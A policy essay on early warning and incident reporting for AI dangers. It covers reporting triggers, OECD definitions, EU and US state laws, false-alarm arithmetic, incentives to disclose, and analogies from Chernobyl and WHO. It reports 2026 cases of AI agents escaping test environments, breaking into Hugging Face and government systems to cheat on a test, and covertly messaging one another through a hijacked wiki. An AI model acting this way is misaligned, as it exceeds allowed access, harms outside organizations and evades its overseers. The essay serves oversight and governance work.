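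Technical bodies would be more credible if they warned about their own countries' models as readily as about rivals' models. They would also need standing permission to send routine alerts, as the staff of a hotline between two powers do.

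## What should set off a warning

Testers with standing permission to send alerts would still need to know which events call for one. A narrow rule would require companies to report only proven harm, while a broader one would also cover hazards, near misses and jumps in what a model can do.

In the case of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the broader rule could have led to a report in May, whereas the narrow rule would not have required one until July. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet from a closed environment, and an internal alert in June did not stop the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In July the models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have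 triggered an earlier response".

The case is weaker evidence than it seems for relying on an earlier trigger alone. The June alert came from inside the company, which could have stopped the test, but the test continued. A regulator with less information might not have done better. An account of one breach also leaves out other tests in which similar signs came to nothing, and a broader rule would have produced reports about those too.

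### Three disputes about what counts

Experts at the Athens Roundtable found three tensions in existing definitions of an AI incident. The Future Society calls the first a choice between "damage-centered" definitions, which require tangible harm, and "concern-centered" ones, which include near misses and hazards.

Damage has advantages as a trigger. A regulator can verify that a waterworks has failed, a company can tell whether it has to report, and few reports waste anyone's time. An accident can also warn of similar ones. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems as an "early warning system", because authorities can spot harmful patterns across reports. This should work for harms that recur, such as a recruitment program wrongly rejecting disabled applicants at one employer after another.

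A duty to report based on damage works badly when the first harm is the one to prevent. In the pump example, it would begin only when criminals attacked on or after day 60, too late for any repair. A duty to report hazards would begin by day 40, when testers reproduced the attack. A duty to report dangerous new abilities would begin on day 12, when the engineer noticed the log entry.

The second tension is whether to count only accidents and malfunctions or also deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. A warning mechanism has little reason to exclude misuse, since a waterworks under attack needs the same repair whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or an AI agent outside human control.

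A third question is whether warnings should cover only discrete events or also diffuse effects on society, such as rapid job losses from automation. Some participants considered such losses a reportable harm, while others saw them as the normal result of a working technology. Either way, job losses suit an annual report better than an alert, because they have no single cause to fix and no duty officer could stop them overnight.

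The Future Society recommends broad definitions with duties that increase with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents but could choose whether to report near misses and early signs. This would limit paperwork, but the reports that give the most time to act would depend on companies' goodwill. Under such rules, OpenAI would not have had to report what its staff saw in May.

A possible remedy is a short list of near misses that companies must report, such as a model escaping from its test environment or breaking into industrial equipment. But in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter argues that rules can unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting and leave government and industry less informed. A short list would carry less of that risk than a duty to report anything odd.

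### The OECD's scale and form

The most widely discussed common vocabulary comes from a 2024 OECD paper that grades incidents and hazards by severity. A serious hazard could plausibly cause a death or another grave harm, and a serious incident has already done so. Near misses count as hazards. The most severe category is an AI disaster, which disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope with its own resources.

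Others use the same terms differently. The AI Incident Database, an independent collection, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* both count near misses as incidents. Two organizations could therefore publish different incident totals for the same month even if they agree on what happened.

A standard form would reduce this confusion. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible questions from four existing databases and classification schemes to 29. Ten were included because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 fill gaps. Countries can use the form under their own laws and decide how to respond to a report.

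Only seven questions are compulsory, covering the title, a description, the AI system's role, the reporter's identity, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The reporter may leave out the date, the country, the name of the system and the steps to reproduce the problem. That makes sense for members of the public, who may not know which model a company used to refuse them a loan.

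Leaving questions optional makes less sense for an urgent warning. A duty officer who learns that a system has caused a "serious hazard", but not which system or where, can do nothing until the optional answers arrive. The form also has no question about how sure the reporter is or how likely the harm is. Perset and colleagues allow others to adapt the form and make more questions compulsory, so a warning desk could fix both problems without designing a new one.

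### What a monitor can learn from the news

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news reports, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small OpenAI model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The software runs daily on events from one to four days earlier.

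The same page gives two figures for the result, about 10 and about 30 entries a day. The higher figure seems right, since the total rose from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December, or about 29 a day.

The monitor is good at detecting public harms far from the leading AI companies. In early December it recorded AI-written phishing emails in Hungarian, voice-cloning fraud in Brazil and a copyright case in Vietnam. A testing institute in London would probably have missed all three. The monitor can also show which subjects are attracting attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing coverage.

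News coverage of AI incidents can increase even when the danger does not. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news articles, had passed the 2024 total by October 2025, but that the rise partly reflected greater media interest.

The monitor's hazards are also a poor guide to what needs an alert. Of the 20 newest entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 5 December 2026, 12 were hazards. Most were forecasts, warnings or business plans, including a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, an investor's fear of human extinction and Tesla's hopes for driverless cars. Two covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Six of the 12 were about the fear that AI would break the encryption that protects banks and private messages. Someone reading the whole list could at least see that this fear was spreading, and one entry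 reported something to act on, Google and Mozilla's replacement of a widely used encryption standard.

The monitor can also misclassify events. In Taiwan, bank staff stopped an elderly man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated pictures. The monitor labelled this an incident, although it was a near miss and therefore a hazard by the OECD's definition.

The main weakness is that journalists cannot report incidents they don't know about. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the monitor's entry for the Hugging Face breach, is dated 21 July, about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs. A faster monitor would have gained a few days at most. The OECD acknowledges that news reports probably reveal only some incidents and is developing a way for people to submit reports directly, which would help if someone with early knowledge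 chose to use it.

### What the law requires

Governments can compel companies to report what journalists cannot see, and several now do.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| EU code of practice for the same models | Serious incident that the model caused or is reasonably suspected of causing | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same | In effect for companies that signed |
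| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority that can respond | In force since January 2026 |
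| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code's two-day limit runs from the moment a company becomes aware of the disruption. Two days is fast, but the warning still comes late because the clock starts only after the disruption has happened. If criminals wrecked the pumps on day 60, a company could comply with the code without reporting anything until day 62.

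California comes closer to an early trigger. Three of its four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The break-in on day 0 of the pump example might appear in such a summary, but possibly not until day 90.

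None of the rules in the table treats a jump in a model's abilities as an incident. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training reaches 10^25 calculations, but that number doesn't show what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement covers "capabilities of concern", although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the agreement's use and implementation unclear.

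The Hugging Face breach showed how uncertain these duties are. LawAI found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered compulsory disclosure under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. In Europe, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved had not yet been released. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

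The European Commission may test that reading. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter said the breaches might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption is upheld, the EU's reporting duty will not cover the stage when the earliest signs appear.

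Another case shows how loose "without undue delay" can be. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September and has filed a report with the EU, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI took days or months to file it.

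No rule in the table requires the recipient to pass a report to another country, although the EU's AI Act allows this under a confidentiality agreement. California's emergency office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary each year. New York's law does not appear to provide for sharing reports abroad either. Officials in Sacramento could therefore receive a report about the pumps on time without it ever being sent to Lisbon.

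### The arithmetic of false alarms

An earlier trigger produces more signals, most of them harmless. Suppose a warning desk receives 1,000 signals, ten of which concern real dangers. Its check catches 90% of the real dangers but wrongly flags 5% of the other signals.

| | Real dangers | Harmless signals | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one check | 9 | About 50 | About 15% |
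| After two checks | About 8 | 2 or 3 | About 77% |

When real dangers are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 signals are real dangers, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless signals. It would produce 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts would be false. If 100 of the 1,000 signals were real dangers, the same check would produce 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so two-thirds would be true.

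A second, independent check of the same quality removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses about one more real danger. In the pump example, the first check ran from day 26 to day 40. Another two-week check would end on day 54, four days too late to start repairs. The desk could run both checks at once, but its second team would then have to examine all 1,000 signals instead of the roughly 59 that passed the first check.

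The second check must also be independent of the first. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, two teams that use the same test may make the same mistake. The second team's result would then make people more confident without giving them much new information.

### When to send an alert

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the danger is real. Sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the alert is wasted if there is no danger. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × L. The desk should therefore send an alert when

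p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If missing a real risk does as much harm as a false alarm, the desk in the example should issue a warning only when a signal has more than a 50% chance of being real. A signal that has passed one check has a 15% chance, so the desk should wait for a second check. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%, and 15% is far more than enough for a warning. A signal that has failed the check has only about a 0.1% chance of being real, so the desk can still set it aside.

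At that ratio a second check would be pointless, because a signal that passed the first check and failed the second would still have an almost 2% chance of being real, which is enough to justify an alert. If a miss were only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending an alert would be about 5%. A second check could then change the decision, and the desk would have to weigh that benefit against the delay.

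This rule assumes that an alert prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, perhaps because many recipients don't act in time, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

For AI, none of the inputs is easy to know. A weather service can estimate the probability p from decades of storms, but *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* points out that AI has no comparable record. Nobody knows whether one, ten or 100 of every 1,000 unusual log entries signal a real danger.

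The loss from a miss, L, can be even harder to settle. Someone who takes human extinction as the possible loss can make L so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, and then every signal justifies an alert. Someone who thinks extinction impossible will set L much lower and issue fewer alerts. They cannot settle their disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to see that they disagree about L and not about the log entry.

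A company that reports a danger in its own model may face a delayed release and bad publicity, but if a danger is missed, the waterworks and its customers suffer most. A company that counts only its own losses will choose a much higher threshold for reporting than the public would want. This is a reason to agree on triggers beforehand instead of leaving each case to the company.

Repeated false alarms make later alerts less effective. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal, in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An AI warning desk would write to the same few hundred officials each time, so they would notice a bad record quickly. C, the harm from a false alarm, therefore includes some of the damage from later dangers that recipients ignore. A desk that counts only the staff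 time wasted today will set C too low and send too many alerts.

### Graded alerts

A desk can reduce this problem by sending alerts at several levels. For years, the World Health Organization's emergency declaration had no intermediate level. Britain's weather service issues yellow, amber and red warnings based on both the likelihood of bad weather and its likely impact. A yellow warning can mean a small chance of severe damage or a high chance of minor disruption, and the forecasters say which.

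Under the alert rule, having several levels helps because each level can request a different action, and the actions differ in the harm they do if the alarm is false. Looking up who owns a type of controller takes a few hours, so it is worth requesting even when the danger is unlikely. Disconnecting the controllers may interrupt a city's water supply, so it needs much stronger evidence.

In the pump example, the regulator could have sent a low-level notice on day 26, marked it as unconfirmed, and asked other countries only to find out which utilities owned the controllers. With that list ready, repairs could have begun as soon as the full alert arrived and been finished in time. If the testers had found nothing, forty ministries would each have lost a few hours to a false alarm.

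AI governance does not yet have such a scale for alerts. The OECD's levels and the EU code's deadlines depend on how severe a harm is or could be, but an alert also needs to include how strong the evidence is. Severity and evidence need separate ratings because a rumour about a catastrophe and a confirmed minor fault call for different actions.

Graded warnings can also fail. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. Officials never lowered it to either of the two calmest colours, and most of the public did not know what to do differently when it changed from yellow to orange. The government abandoned the scale in 2011. An official who fears blame for missing a threat will be tempted to keep the level high, and recipients will soon ignore a permanent warning. Each AI alert would therefore need a specific request and an expiry date, so that someone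 has to justify keeping it in force.

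## Whether those who see a danger first will report it

A warning desk can grade only the dangers reported to it, and the people who see a danger first often have good reasons to keep quiet. Companies risk damage to their reputation, legal liability and closer attention from regulators, according to The Future Society. A state that reports an outbreak or an accident may lose trade and tourists, and the officials responsible may lose their jobs.

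A simple inequality captures the choice. Let B be what the company or state itself gains by reporting, and C what disclosure costs it (C no longer means the cost of a false alarm). P is the penalty for keeping silent, and q is the chance that somebody discovers the silence. Reporting pays when

B + q × P > C, which is the same as q > (C − B) / P.

With made-up values of C = 10, B = 2 and P = 20, a company will report only if q, its chance of discovery, exceeds 40%. A company that puts that chance at 25% will therefore stay silent. If legal protection for those who report halves C, the threshold falls to 15% and the same company will report. Doubling P, the penalty for silence, would lower the threshold only to 20%.

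Some penalties make silence more attractive. Suppose a government adds a fine of 10 for the incident itself, whoever reveals it. C rises to 20 and P to 30, so q must now exceed 60%. If the government fines companies only for staying silent, C stays at 10 and the threshold falls to about 27%. A fine for the incident may still be worthwhile because it encourages companies to prevent incidents, but it also encourages them to hide the ones they fail to prevent. Experts at the Athens Roundtable described the same trade-off. They thought that punitive rules discourage disclosure, that voluntary schemes miss serious harms, and that compulsory schemes can fill up with poor reports that companies file only to comply.

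The inequality assumes a single decision-maker who already knows about the danger. In practice, an engineer, a company lawyer and a chief executive stand to lose different things, and sometimes nobody has noticed the danger.

### The AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents from at least four developers left their test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so these cases are a fairly harmless test of who warns whom.

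| Developer and affected party | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | First signs in late May; internal alert on 27 June | Detected the intrusion itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare statistics service | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
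| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Date not public | 18 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July (Willison, 2026). It knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies first spoke. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates OpenAI's internal alert to 27 June, almost three weeks before Hugging Face's announcement.

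OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review started two days later and had found three cases by the next day, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic told the public within a week of starting the review, but it didn't start until about three months after the earliest case.

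Irregular, an outside firm, ran the tests in which Anthropic's models went astray, and also tested models for Meta and Google. Meta disclosed a break-in about a week after Anthropic did, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Google confirmed its three cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Yet Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's position that it made sure the three companies knew, that they suffered no damage, and that the model's behaviour was not a case of misalignment.

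By August Google had reason to think the case would become public anyway, because the testing firm knew about it and two competitors had already described similar cases. If q was that high, the penalty for silence probably looked small. American state reporting laws may not have applied. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the federal computer crime law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. Google may also have thought it had done enough by telling the three companies.

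A warning system that relies on government testers will sometimes need them, like the companies, to report incidents in their own work. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Three months to reach Canberra

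The best record of a slow warning comes from Australia, where the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents them chronologically. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare service on 19 June. The company's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

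Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived and three months after the breach.

The inequality can explain only the 29 days. A higher penalty for silence could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach only by giving it a reason to search sooner. Australia was responsible for the final nine days of delay, which a staffed contact point might have reduced to an hour. Australia's institute belongs to the international network of government testers, but it heard about the breach no earlier than the prime minister's staff did.

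Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI later apologized and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. On 23 September, Sam Altman both asked the UN Security Council for rapid incident reporting and spoke by telephone with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Australia's inquiry will consider whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

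American authorities have added to the risks developers face. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. California's did the same at the start of October, a day after reports that a federal probe of several developers would probably widen (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California sued on 16 November. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI answers that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. It also says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has found.

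A competitor could conclude from this that disclosure is dangerous, which raises C, or that partial disclosure is dangerous, which raises P. California's suit supports both conclusions. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of the 80 events once, the penalty would be about $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court order restricting how the company tests its models would harm it much more.

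The figure of 80 is an allegation, and many of those events may have been trivial. Still, the table can list only incidents that eventually became public, so it probably makes developers look more forthcoming than they are.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that EU law covered this breach but may not cover future ones. Küsters thinks even this breach was probably exempt. Companies have little reason to fear a penalty for not reporting as long as lawyers disagree about whether the law requires it. None of these accounts describes one government passing a warning to another.

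### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The Soviet Union told other countries nothing for nearly three days after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish engineers first suspected their own plant, then worked out from the wind and the mix of particles that the source was in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening a Soviet newsreader announced the accident in a few sentences.

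The days of silence mattered because radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days. Most of the danger from contaminated milk is therefore in the first weeks, when a warning lets parents keep their children from drinking it. By 2005, doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers. The UN's scientific committee on radiation attributes a substantial share of them to contaminated milk. The Soviet government did not need a treaty to warn these people, who were its own citizens.

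Governments still negotiated a treaty that summer, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They adopted it on 26 September 1986, and it entered into force a month later. About 130 states have since joined. A member must notify states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if a nuclear facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident, and data on the release and the weather follow as they become available. Each member also keeps a contact point open at all hours.

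The convention sets no fine for failing to report an accident and gives the IAEA no right to inspect. The state where the accident happened decides for itself whether the radioactive release could matter to other countries, and reporting accidents that involve nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Countries have a mixed record of reporting nuclear accidents. Japan kept the IAEA informed from the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, although other governments complained about gaps in the information. But Fukushima was on television around the world, so Japan could not have kept it secret. A release in the autumn of 2017 was less visible. Monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless traces of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and wind patterns suggested that it came from the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied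 any release. In 2019 a team of about 70 scientists analysed more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that Mayak was the likely source, but Russia has not accepted responsibility. Although discovery was almost certain, Russia had little reason to report the release because being discovered had almost no consequences for it.

A state can also make discovery less likely. In August 2019, days after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile-testing site, several radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data to the international network that detects nuclear tests. Russia said sending the data was voluntary.

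An AI agent that enters a foreign network also leaves traces, and Hugging Face found such traces much as the Swedes found particles. But in the pump example, no foreign instrument could have detected the break-in on day 0.

### Outbreaks and unofficial sources

The World Health Organization (WHO) has rules that depend less on a government's honesty. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and took effect in their modern form in 2007, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. Its officials ask four questions:

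- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two positive answers oblige the government to report. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, always count.

WHO can also act on news stories, doctors' messages and information from other governments. It must then ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is grave enough. The director-general takes advice from an expert committee and may declare an emergency even if the affected country objects. But WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's consent.

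In the first weeks of COVID-19, unofficial sources worked better than the duty to notify. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health authority sent hospitals urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and copies leaked online within hours. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from the authority's public bulletin and from press reports. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received the first details, on 44 patients, on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. That day police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues. On 11 January a team in Shanghai published the virus's genome without waiting for official permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day.

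In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed these weeks. It credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the unusual cases quickly but found the international procedures too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It judged that the outbreak probably qualified as an emergency by 22 January, when WHO's expert committee first met, eight days before WHO declared one. The panel wanted WHO to be free to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

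Outside sources told WHO that something was wrong in Wuhan, but not how easily the virus spread between people. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it spread this way until 20 January. Outsiders who detect an AI agent in their network will face the same limit, because the developer holds the logs and the model.

South Africa, unlike China, promptly reported what its scientists had found, and suffered for it. On 24 November 2021 it told WHO about a heavily mutated form of the virus, later called Omicron. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next evening, and dozens of governments followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported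 it.

Within months, the same network of scientists reported two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5, though one might have expected South Africa to say less the next time. Academic researchers gain recognition by publishing, so their benefit from reporting (B) may well have been higher than their government's, and they did not run the airlines or hotels that would bear most of the cost (C). One group of scientists is thin evidence, but it favours letting people other than ministers report a danger.

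WHO members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes have been in force since September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and response. The money gives countries more to gain from taking part. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they do not give WHO the investigative powers that the panel wanted.

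### What makes a report more likely

Governments could make reporting of AI dangers more attractive in five ways, and no single arrangement can supply them all.

| Remedy | Forum open to every state | Channel between two powers | Bloc or coalition | Technical body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detection | Could collect outside reports, as WHO does | Intelligence services may detect incidents but hesitate to reveal how | The EU can demand documents and test models | Yes, if companies or the law give it access |
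| Protection for those who report | Could agree on principles; states would have to apply them | Could promise not to retaliate for accidents reported promptly | Can write it into law | Can hide names but cannot bind regulators |
| Help in return | Yes, if members fund it | Could help stop a runaway agent | Yes, through shared funds and testers | Yes, with repairs and test results |
| Whistleblower channels | Could receive tips but not stop a dismissal | No | Can require them and punish retaliation | Could receive tips in confidence |
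| Relief from antitrust risk | No | No; each government would act at home | The EU can, because it enforces competition law | No, but could pass reports between rivals |

Independent detection has the strongest evidence. It exposed Chernobyl, the outbreak in Wuhan and the intrusion at Hugging Face. It has also worked from outside an AI company. When OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites, the research lab Transluce reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack another, according to ABC News. The ruthenium case shows the limit of detection alone, since a high q does little if P is close to zero. Of the four arrangements, only the EU's currently combines a right to investigate with large fines.

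The best evidence that protection encourages reporting is aviation's confidential reporting system, which has drawn millions of reports by waiving some penalties for pilots who file them. But national laws cannot protect a reporter from penalties imposed by other countries, such as the flight bans against South Africa. The equivalent for AI would be a dozen governments banning all of a developer's products after it promptly reported a fault in one. States could promise in a UN forum not to do this. However, the health rules already require governments to justify travel restrictions to WHO, and WHO can do little to those that ignore the requirement. Any promise would also need exceptions, so that a company could not escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it.

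States want something in return for their information, as a dispute over influenza showed. In early 2007 Indonesia, which was suffering the most deaths from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories. It objected that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement under which manufacturers pay towards preparedness and set aside part of their vaccine production in a pandemic. For AI, a government that reported a strange scam or a damaged controller could receive testers and a repair in exchange. This would appeal more to states without a testing institute than to OpenAI or Google, which need little technical help.

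Whistleblowers can report a danger even when their employer has more to gain from silence. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where the law often gave whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41% of the cases to light, against 14% in other industries. This suggests that employees respond to incentives, although fraud is easier to recognize than a dangerous new AI ability, and a reward based on recovered money would not suit cases where the harm was prevented and there may be no money to recover.

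California's SB 53 already protects some AI whistleblowers. The Future Society wants laws to void confidentiality agreements that stop staff from reporting AI hazards to the authorities, and it asks companies to give staff a way to raise concerns outside the normal chain of management. The OpenAI employees who saw the first signs in May might have used such a route. Calling a foreign government would be much riskier for an engineer because it could look like espionage, so whistleblower channels have to start within the engineer's own country or bloc.

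The evidence for antitrust relief is the weakest. Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and The Future Society reports that fear of breaking it discourages them from sharing safety information. It proposes safe harbours, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. A 1998 American law set a precedent by giving companies limited antitrust protection when they exchanged information about the year-2000 computer bug. But American banks had been sharing information about threats through their own centre for 16 years before Congress passed the 2015 law that protects such exchanges. A narrow exemption for facts about incidents would probably make cautious lawyers more willing to approve sharing, provided that it did not cover prices or release dates. It would not help with reports to governments or victims, which raise no antitrust problem. OpenAI, for example,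 said it delayed telling Australia because its investigation was unfinished.

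## Whether a large membership can be fast and keep secrets

A prompt report does little good if it goes no further than the first government that receives it. Supporters of a universal forum often argue that only a central office can relay it to the rest, citing the number of lines needed. Connecting each of the UN's 193 members directly to every other would take 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 lines, while connecting each to a hub would take 193.

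Most of those 18,528 lines would rarely carry an AI warning, because neither of the states they connect would host a frontier developer. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the Geneva session on safety, reports 59 notable AI models in 2025 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. If three states hosted all the frontier developers, linking them to the other 190 would take 3 × 190 = 570 lines, and linking them to each other would take three more, for a total of 573. The hub would then save only about two-thirds of the lines. With two host states, the total would fall to 383, about twice what the hub needs.

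This smaller network works well for warnings that start with a developer, but less well for those that start with a victim. If Fiji discovers a scam that could spread to Paraguay, it cannot warn Paraguay directly and has to go through one of the three host states, which might hesitate to pass on bad news about its own companies.

Communication lines also cost less than they did when they ran on undersea teleprinter cables, and one email can reach 193 governments as easily as ten. But it takes years to agree on who answers, in which language, and what the recipient may do with a company's secrets. Three hosts would have to negotiate up to 573 such agreements, whereas a hub could offer every state the same one.

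A hub can also compare reports. Suppose power companies in Chile, Thailand and Morocco each notice one strange intrusion and decide it isn't worth pursuing. An analyst who sees all three may recognize the same AI agent at work. Comparing reports only helps if they use words the same way. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the Geneva session that his firm had tried to match AI rules from different countries automatically and found it hard. "Transparency" in one standard meant that a model's decisions could be explained, while in the EU's law it meant keeping logs and other evidence.

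If a hub fails, all its members lose their warnings at once. A cyberattack or a single government could cause this. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed a month later. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team that October, but for several months nobody did the panel's job. States that join an AI hub would be wise to keep their direct lines as a backup.

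### Secrets and votes

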